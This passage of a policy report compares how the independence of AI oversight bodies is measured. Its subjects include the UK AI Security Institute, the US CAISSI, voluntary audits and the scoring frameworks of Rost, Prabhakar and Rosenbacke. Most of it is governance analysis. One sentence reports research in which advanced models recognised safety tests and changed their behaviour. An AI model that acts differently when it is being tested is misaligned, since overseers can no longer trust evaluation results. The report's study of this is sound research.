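The measures also omit funding, so a large cut to either body's budget would not change TOR or VUL. The American centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News. Legislators have more say over funding than over names, because Congress and Parliament vote on spending, but a British minister can usually shift funds between teams in the same department.

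The centre has disclosed more about its research than it first appeared. By early December, NIST was asking for public comments on a CAISSI draft about measuring how much AI helps people carry out particular tasks. Earlier in the year, it had published assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Both models are Chinese and openly available, so the centre did not need their developers' permission to test them or publish the results.

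### Access by agreement

Hanretty and Koop deliberately measured only independence from politicians. They recognised that independence from regulated companies was a separate subject, and perhaps another dimension of the same concept. A measure of an AI safety institute's independence that leaves this out ignores the companies that control the institute's access to the most important evidence.

Under Kelly, the American institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test models before release. By June 2026 the centre had added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It had also renegotiated the older agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directives. All these agreements depend on the companies' consent. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head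 of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, notes that a presidential order asks developers to submit new models for review but does not make testing mandatory.

The British institute has no legal power to demand a model either, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri say its access has been under threat. A company that dislikes a finding can send the next model late, allow less time for tests or stop cooperating. Even if the company makes no threat, the institute could worry about this when deciding how bluntly to write a report. There is no public evidence that either institute has softened a finding for this reason, but outsiders would struggle to detect it if one had.

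The institutes defend their reliance on AI companies by arguing that they could not do the work any other way. Kyle said in his statement that the British institute's work was built on strong partnerships with leading developers, which allowed the government to run scientifically informed tests. The AI Security Institute has since expanded its work with Google DeepMind through a new research agreement. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests, which a body more distant from the companies might not have found.

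The defence makes a persuasive case for close contact, but a weaker one for keeping it voluntary. Testers need explanations from the engineers who built a model, and may need access to non-public versions or records. Medicines regulators also talk to drug companies constantly, but a company that stops answering them cannot sell its drug. Legal powers would have limits too. A company might hand over only the minimum required, and a British law might be hard to enforce against an American developer that had not yet released its model in Britain.

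### Staff, pay and computing power

Markson's *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (2025) reports that Leung was governance lead at OpenAI before joining the British institute. In August 2025 she began splitting her time between the institute and the prime minister's office, where she reported directly to Starmer and Kyle. The Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that she would give up both full-time roles at the end of September for personal reasons. She became the institute's vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University.

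An index like the OECD's, which covers leaders' previous jobs in the industry, would count Leung's time at OpenAI against the institute. But she also helped build the institute's technical research capability, which few people without experience at a developer could have done. Employment history cannot distinguish useful knowledge from lingering loyalty. It would be more useful to know whether the institute keeps staff from testing their former employers' models, and for how long.

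Burns's case suggests that cutting a tie to a company does not always make an oversight body more independent. Removing a director who had worked at Anthropic made the centre less connected to one developer. But if the reported motive is correct, it also showed the remaining staff that they could lose their jobs over the administration's quarrels with particular companies. A tester who feared this might be tempted to be harder on Anthropic than on its competitors.

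The institutes and the companies have to recruit from the same small group of people, and the British institute pays less than the companies do. The American centre's budget leaves little room to compete. If a specialist costs $400,000 a year in pay and overheads, the entire $10 million would employ 25, with nothing left for computing. Testing a model on long tasks many times also takes a lot of computing power. If the model is closed, the institute will usually have to run those tests on the developer's own servers, which gives the company control over another part of the test.

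ABC News reports that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The request may be entirely public-spirited, since a better-funded centre could do better tests, but it still means that a company is lobbying for the budget of the body that examines it. Gilardi's funding item would not capture this, because the money comes from Congress regardless of who asked for it.

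### Who pays private evaluators

Private evaluators have a more direct financial tie. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, say that developers largely control what outsiders test, who tests it, who pays and what anyone publishes. A developer that invites an evaluator in without paying can still restrict what the evaluator reports, while one that commissions and pays for the work creates a conflict of interest. Developers have reportedly also withheld details of their models and given evaluators very little time. Kalkar and colleagues work for evaluation organisations, so they have an interest in how this market develops.

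In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic then helped the consulting firm Accenture set up an evaluation practice. Kalkar and colleagues report that there are already tensions over publishing the findings. Embedded evaluators may see far more than outsiders, but they rely on the company for both access and fees.

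Reuters reported in December that the six companies in the voluntary White House accord of 29 September had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. These terms let a company look for an auditor whose approach it likes, though that auditor may still be excellent.

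When asked at the September meeting whether the industry needed regulation, Trump spoke of "tremendous self-regulation" and said the Justice Department and the FBI could deal with wrongdoing (IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026)). In November, ABC News found that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. The December deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but not whether the auditor is free to report unfavorable findings.

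Some American states have gone further, according to Kalkar and colleagues:

| State | What the law does |
|---|---|
| Illinois | Requires large developers to have annual independent audits of catastrophic risks from 2028 |
| California | Lets evaluators earn an official designation by showing expertise and independence, but does not require developers to use them |
| Connecticut | Sets up a pilot in which the state can select up to five evaluators |

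As introduced in Congress in July, the FRONTIER Act would require an assessment every six months by an organisation licensed through the Commerce Department. Licensing can exclude unqualified evaluators, but it does much less to stop a developer from choosing the most lenient qualified one. A legal audit requirement has the same weakness if the developer picks the auditor.

Kalkar and colleagues therefore treat collecting the money, selecting evaluators and paying them as separate problems, and consider using an intermediary to handle the funds. In a simple version, every large developer would pay a levy into a common fund. The intermediary would assign an evaluator to each model and pay the evaluator from the fund. If an evaluator reported a serious danger, the developer could not retaliate by taking away the evaluator's next contract. This would cost taxpayers nothing, which is one of their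 conditions.

Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has called for an independent standards body modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers and is funded by the firms it oversees. Spreading the cost across an industry does less to protect independence when there are only a few very large companies, because each one's contribution matters and they may all want the same thing. The government could appoint the managers of a shared fund, but evaluators might then worry about displeasing ministers. A scorer would have to check who appoints and dismisses the fund's managers, as they would for the heads of a regulator.

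### Can an agency serve two masters?

The AI bodies give mixed support to Maggetti's claim, which Hanretty and Koop quote, that an agency "cannot be a servant of two masters" and so should depend on politicians or on companies, but not on both:

| Body | Dependence on politicians | Dependence on companies | Fits the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British institute | High: ministers set its remit and can move it | High: it needs their consent to test unreleased models | No |
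| American centre | High: the administration can replace its head and change its duties | High: it needs their consent too | No |
| Spain's AESIA | High: ministries hold most seats on its board | Probably low: it can inspect companies within the limits of EU law | Yes |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Fairly low | High: the companies hire them | Yes |

Four cases are too few to settle a general claim, and the ratings are rough judgements. But the two exceptions suggest that the claim is too broad, because answering to both a government and AI companies causes a problem only when they want different things. A government that hopes AI companies will invest, and that prefers voluntary review, can give its institute much the same instructions as the companies would, so the institute can easily follow both.

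When politicians and an AI company disagree, the politicians can override the company quite easily. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models from the market. It lifted the restriction by the end of the month, after the commerce secretary said he was satisfied with the company's safety plans. Sizov notes that the department's own testing centre was not central to the dispute.

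In September, American developers withheld models from the British institute for 17 days at the White House's request. The institute's dependence on the companies gave a foreign government a way to interfere, because the White House could influence the developers more easily than the British government could.

Both institutes depend on companies largely because politicians have not given them the power to demand access. Political control can therefore leave an agency dependent on industry's goodwill. A law that let the American centre require developers to submit models for testing would reduce that dependence, but the commerce secretary could still replace the centre's director at will.

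## Scoring schemes designed for AI governance

Three frameworks published in 2026 deal with AI governance directly, and all of them cover dependence on AI companies, which indices based on statutes mostly leave out. But none of their designers reports testing whether two people using the same framework would reach the same verdicts, and one framework combines a body's independence and its powers into a single mark.

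*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates six governance arrangements, including the British institute. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) provides a method for scoring all of a country's AI policies together. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes questions about who can stop an AI developer, and a test of whether the people judging the answers are independent.

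### Six ratings for the British institute

Rost asks the same six questions, drawn from political theory, about each arrangement and answers each question with a rating of strong, adequate, strained or failing. An appendix lists the evidence that each rating requires.

| Dimension | Question | British institute | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Do people get public reasons they could reasonably accept? | Strained | Ministers set it up without legislation and changed its remit |
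| Accountability | Do those in charge have to disclose and defend what they do, and face consequences? | Adequate | It publishes evaluations, and a parliamentary committee scrutinises it |
| Corrigibility | Can an outside authority correct or halt the AI system? | Failing | It cannot demand information, require changes or block a release |
| Non-domination | Can affected people challenge decisions effectively? | Strained | Developers can stop cooperating, and its remit excludes bias |
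| Subsidiarity | Does the lowest level of government that can decide well do the deciding? | Adequate | It works with institutes abroad and shares its testing software |
| Institutional resilience | Would the arrangement survive pressure or the failure of one part? | Strained | It has no founding law, and nothing would replace it |

For accountability, Rost uses three conditions from the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, which together are stricter than a duty to explain. Information about a body's conduct must be available, the body must be required to justify that conduct to another person or institution, and that person or institution must be able to impose consequences.

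The British institute's published reports help with the first condition and parliamentary scrutiny with the second. But Rost notes that Britain has no effective system for reporting AI incidents, and that nobody has to tell Parliament when a developer refuses to provide a model. An "adequate" rating requires all three conditions, but Rost doesn't identify anyone who can impose consequences on the institute. A minister can replace its director, which might count, though that is closer to control than to accountability.

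The rating is also hard to compare with the "strong" one for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices that use AI. Rost's FDA rating mainly covers how far manufacturers answer to the agency, which can recall their products, while the British rating largely covers how far the institute itself answers to Parliament and the public. A rating of how far developers answer to the British institute would probably be "failing", because the institute cannot impose any consequences on them.

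The resilience rating of "strained" looks generous. In Rost's appendix, "strained" means there is some backup, but it is limited or untested, while "failing" means a single point of failure, no backup and demonstrated fragility. The institute seems closer to "failing", because nothing would replace it and politicians have already changed its scope. The main argument for the milder rating is that the institute has made its testing software, Inspect, publicly available, so others could keep using it if the institute closed. But Rost concedes that software gives only partial protection if nobody has the authority to act on its results.

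The six dimensions do not include independence. Political control of the institute instead affects several ratings, and some facts count more than once. The 2025 change of name and remit counts against legitimacy, non-domination and resilience, and the developers' freedom to withdraw counts against corrigibility and non-domination. The institute's four ratings below "adequate" therefore partly reflect the same problems.

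### How the other arrangements compare

| Arrangement | Legitimacy | Accountability | Corrigibility | Non-domination | Subsidiarity | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing software in US courts | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| FDA regulation of medical AI | Adequate | Strong | Strong | Adequate | Adequate | Strained |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
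| International nuclear inspections | Adequate | Strong | Strained | Strained | Strong | Adequate |
| AI developers' voluntary commitments | Failing | Failing | Strained | Failing | Strained | Failing |

The FDA scores best, though Rost lowers its resilience rating because the agency has lost about 15% of its staff. The EU AI Act loses marks for accountability partly because companies assess most high-risk systems themselves, and partly because only three of the 27 member states had named both required national authorities by early 2025.

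Rost supports an "adequate" rating for the Act's subsidiarity by citing Spain's AESIA as an example of how member states can choose different designs. AESIA's low score for formal independence would not affect this rating, since a country can choose its own design and still let ministers run the regulator.

Voluntary commitments get a better rating on corrigibility than the British institute because developers can correct their own systems. This is hard to accept, since the question is about outside authority, and developers who work with the British institute can correct their systems too. Rost concedes that a reviewer could reasonably rate the voluntary commitments "failing".

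Rost also suggests that oversight comes under more strain as AI systems become more capable than the people overseeing them, but acknowledges that weak institutions could explain the same pattern. The voluntary commitments cover the most capable models and are also the weakest arrangement. Without them, there is little trend: sentencing software has three ratings below "adequate", the FDA has one, the EU has three and the British institute has four.

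The more useful idea is that an overseer must be able to understand what it oversees. Rost's companion paper, *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), illustrates this with central banks. Legislators can hold an independent central bank to account because, with help from staff economists, they can tell whether it is meeting its inflation target. They can also question and eventually replace its leaders. If legislators could no longer judge the bank's performance, its published minutes, its testimony and their power over appointments would all become less useful at the same time.

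AI testers may already face a version of this problem. Rost cites research in which advanced models recognised safety tests with nearly 80% accuracy and changed their behaviour. A body with secure leaders, generous funding and full access to a model could still get misleading results, and this would not affect its score on Gilardi's index.

### One mark for independence and authority

Prabhakar and colleagues use 25 criteria in five categories: safety, feasibility, scope, the rights of affected people, and social and economic effects. Each criterion has one or more sub-criteria, which an evaluator marks from 1 (absent) to 5 (comprehensive). The evaluator first fixes a list of official laws and policies as of a given date, then cites the provision behind each mark. If the evaluator cannot establish whether a provision exists, they mark the item "not scorable" and exclude it from the average.

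Prabhakar and colleagues have not yet scored a whole country. In their only worked example, they score legal force, giving 5 to the EU AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act and 2 to Singapore's voluntary framework.

The "Independence and Authority" sub-criterion mixes a body's freedom from political or corporate influence with its legal powers, as Gilardi's index does. A mark of 4 requires significant independence and defined powers, such as investigating or issuing fines. A mark of 3 is for a body with some measures for independence but limited or unclear powers. The evaluator chooses the highest mark whose whole description fits.

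Consider two invented bodies:

| | Body A | Body B |
|---|---|---|
| Head | Serves one eight-year term, and only a court can remove them | Serves for as long as the minister wishes |
| Money | Parliament guarantees its budget for five years | The minister sets its budget each year |
| Other protection | Ministers cannot give it instructions | The law makes it report to the ministry's top civil servant instead of the minister |
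| Powers | It can publish advice | It can inspect developers, fine them and block models |
| Mark | 3 | 3 |

Neither body can get a 4, because Body A has almost no powers and Body B has almost no independence. Body B does have a formal reporting structure, which Prabhakar and colleagues give as an example of a measure for independence. Read strictly, none of the descriptions fits Body B, because a 3 is for bodies with limited or unclear powers and Body B's powers are extensive and clear. An evaluator who treated each description as a minimum would give it a 3.

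If independence and authority were marked separately, Body A might score 5 for independence and 1 for authority, and Body B might score 2 and 5. Legislators could then see that Body A needs powers and Body B needs protection from interference. The single mark would also hide whether interference came from a minister or a developer, because it covers both.

Prabhakar and colleagues say they split any item that combined features that can differ in practice. By that rule, they should have split this one, though they did keep a policy's legal force separate from its level of detail.

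The mark hardly affects a country's total in any case. Each category has a weight of one fifth, there are six criteria in the category on feasibility, and this criterion has four sub-criteria. The weight of the mark is therefore

1/5 × 1/6 × 1/4 = 1/120

Raising this mark from 1 to 5 adds only 0.03 to the total score, which also ranges from 1 to 5. Having a detailed implementation plan instead of none adds 0.13, because the plan is the only sub-criterion under its heading. Prabhakar and colleagues advise readers to look at the category and criterion results before the total. This helps, but the criterion result still combines this mark with three others.

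Their accountability criterion covers who is responsible for AI systems, who is liable for harm and how victims can seek redress. A regulator that could block a model without giving reasons would lose no marks on it. However, another sub-criterion, which has no equivalent in Gilardi's index, covers an oversight body's funding and expertise. A mark of 5 requires substantial long-term funding reserved for the body, specific high-level expertise, and plans for recruiting, keeping and training staff.

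### Who can remove a member, and who pays them

Rosenbacke and colleagues would begin by asking developers, investors, governments and companies that use AI three questions. Who inside the organisation can stop a system, and who is accountable for the decision to go ahead? Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds new AI faster than anyone can check it?

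An acceptable answer must include a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a power to stop that somebody has used or tested. An honest admission that nobody has used or tested that power is also acceptable. Answers are not graded on a scale. A small independent body would decide whether each response counts as an answer and publish its reasons, but it would issue "no ratings, no certificates".

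The body's own independence would depend on who can remove its members and who pays them. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose five to seven members with fixed three-year terms, removable only by a majority of the other members. Developers and investors would pay into a common pool, with no contributor providing more than 20%. No developer or fund being judged would have a seat.

The test is easy to apply to the bodies in earlier sections. The answers below are original and simplified:

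| Body | Who can remove its leaders | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| British institute | The government | The government |
| American centre | The government | The government |
| Spain's AESIA | A board on which ministries have a majority | Mostly the state |
| Auditors under the White House accord | The developer | The developer |
| Body proposed by Rosenbacke and colleagues | Its other members | Developers and investors, through a common fund |

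This takes minutes and identifies whom each body has most reason to please. It also separates independence from powers. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat the authority to stop a developer separately, and would give it to a supervisor working inside the company who could halt large training runs, the release of highly capable models, or the use of AI agents outside a closed test environment.

The test leaves out a good deal, though. The British institute's dependence on developers for access is missing from the table. Rosenbacke and colleagues recognise this problem elsewhere, where they expect even their supervisor to rely on the developer for access and for the expertise to interpret what it finds. They would publish every limit on access so that outsiders could see the dependence.

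The proposed body also has weaknesses that the older indices would detect. For example, a three-year term scores only 0.20 on Gilardi's item. Rosenbacke and colleagues do not specify who would appoint the first members or whether anyone could serve twice. Only members can remove one another, but a majority could use this rule to expel a dissenter. The 20% cap guarantees at least five contributors, but they could still jointly refuse to pay.

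### Whether another rater would agree

Most questions in the older indices have answers that a coder can look up. Even so, a few doubtful clauses made AESIA's score on Gilardi's index uncertain. Coders have more room to disagree about whether an institution is "adequate" or "strained".

Rost designed the framework, did all 36 ratings alone, and calls adding independent raters the most important next step. The appendix marks three ratings as borderline, two for the EU AI Act and one for voluntary commitments. None of the British ratings is marked, although those for accountability and resilience are easy to dispute.

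Prabhakar and colleagues propose a better procedure but have no results from it yet. Evaluators would score separately and calculate their agreement before discussing differences. For two evaluators, they recommend weighted kappa, a statistic that equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. A disagreement between scores of 1 and 5 lowers kappa more than one between 3 and 4.

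Two coders might disagree about whether a developer's response to one of the three questions is good enough, though they would probably agree about who pays a body. Rosenbacke and colleagues labelled fifty older safeguards, such as juries and product recalls, by the question each one illustrates, but do not report that anyone else checked the labels. Three of the four researchers also disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

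Getting a second rating need not take much work. For *Beyond Training* (2026), the author and a second rater judged how close seven methods of governing AI models in use were to being deployable. On 20 June, before seeing the second rater's ratings, the author sealed their own ratings and predictions of how the two sets would differ. The second rater had a description of each method but not the author's ratings. A second rater could repeat a study of Rost's size in the same way.

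Larger projects can have two people code a sample of their data. The AI Pluralism Index, which rates companies and other producers of AI, does this for each edition, according to *Measuring What Matters* (2025). Its designers also check whether the ranking changes when they leave out one group of indicators.

*Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) scores 135 countries out of 100 using more than 68,000 data points collected by researchers in every region. In a foreword, Vilas Dhar, who heads a foundation, says that just 28 of the countries have built independent oversight bodies. That count is useful, but it lacks detail about each body, such as how a minister could put pressure on it.

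### What the two traditions could borrow

| Scheme | Separates independence from powers? | Could another coder repeat it? | Covers dependence on companies? | Covers technical capacity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilardi's index | No | Mostly | No, and industry fees raise the score | No |
| Hanretty and Koop's model | Yes, after they dropped the item on competence | Mostly, with good agreement in one check | No | No |
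| OECD indicators | Mostly | Mostly for law, less so for practice | Partly | Hardly |
| Rost | No, because independence has no rating of its own | Untested | Yes | Yes |
| Prabhakar and colleagues | No | Untested | Partly, in the same mark as political influence | Yes, as funding and expertise |
| Rosenbacke and colleagues | Yes | Probably for the two-part test, otherwise untested | Yes for money and dismissal | Only in their discussion |

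The designers of AI frameworks could adopt the older indices' narrow questions. An evaluator would record who appoints an oversight body's head, for how long, and who can dismiss them, rather than judge whether the body has "significant operational independence". Two evaluators who disagreed could then find the clause they read differently. The AI frameworks also need questions about what the oversight body itself must explain, and to whom, separate from those about what developers must explain to it.

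Researchers who use the older indices could add questions about access. For example, when a developer refuses to let an oversight body test a model before release, the body might get 1.00 if it can compel access, 0.50 if it must report the refusal to parliament and 0.00 if the refusal has no consequence. This item belongs in the score for powers, since compelling access is a power. Better items for independence from industry would be whether the body can publish a critical finding without the developer's consent and run its tests on its own computers.

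An AI governance index could also adopt the "not scorable" category, with some care. Prabhakar and colleagues would give a country 1 if a thorough search found no provision, whereas Hanretty and Koop would treat a law's silence on dismissal as missing data. An index could distinguish between a law with a weak rule, a law with no rule, and a case where the coder could not find out.

Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest measuring independence in practice by counting how many of a developer's decisions changed after somebody challenged them. This measure would suit young bodies better than turnover. An AI safety institute could publish a similar count of releases that developers delayed or altered after its tests, and the first figures could be ready within a year. A low count would need explaining, because it could mean that the models were safe, the testers were timid or the developers ignored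 them.
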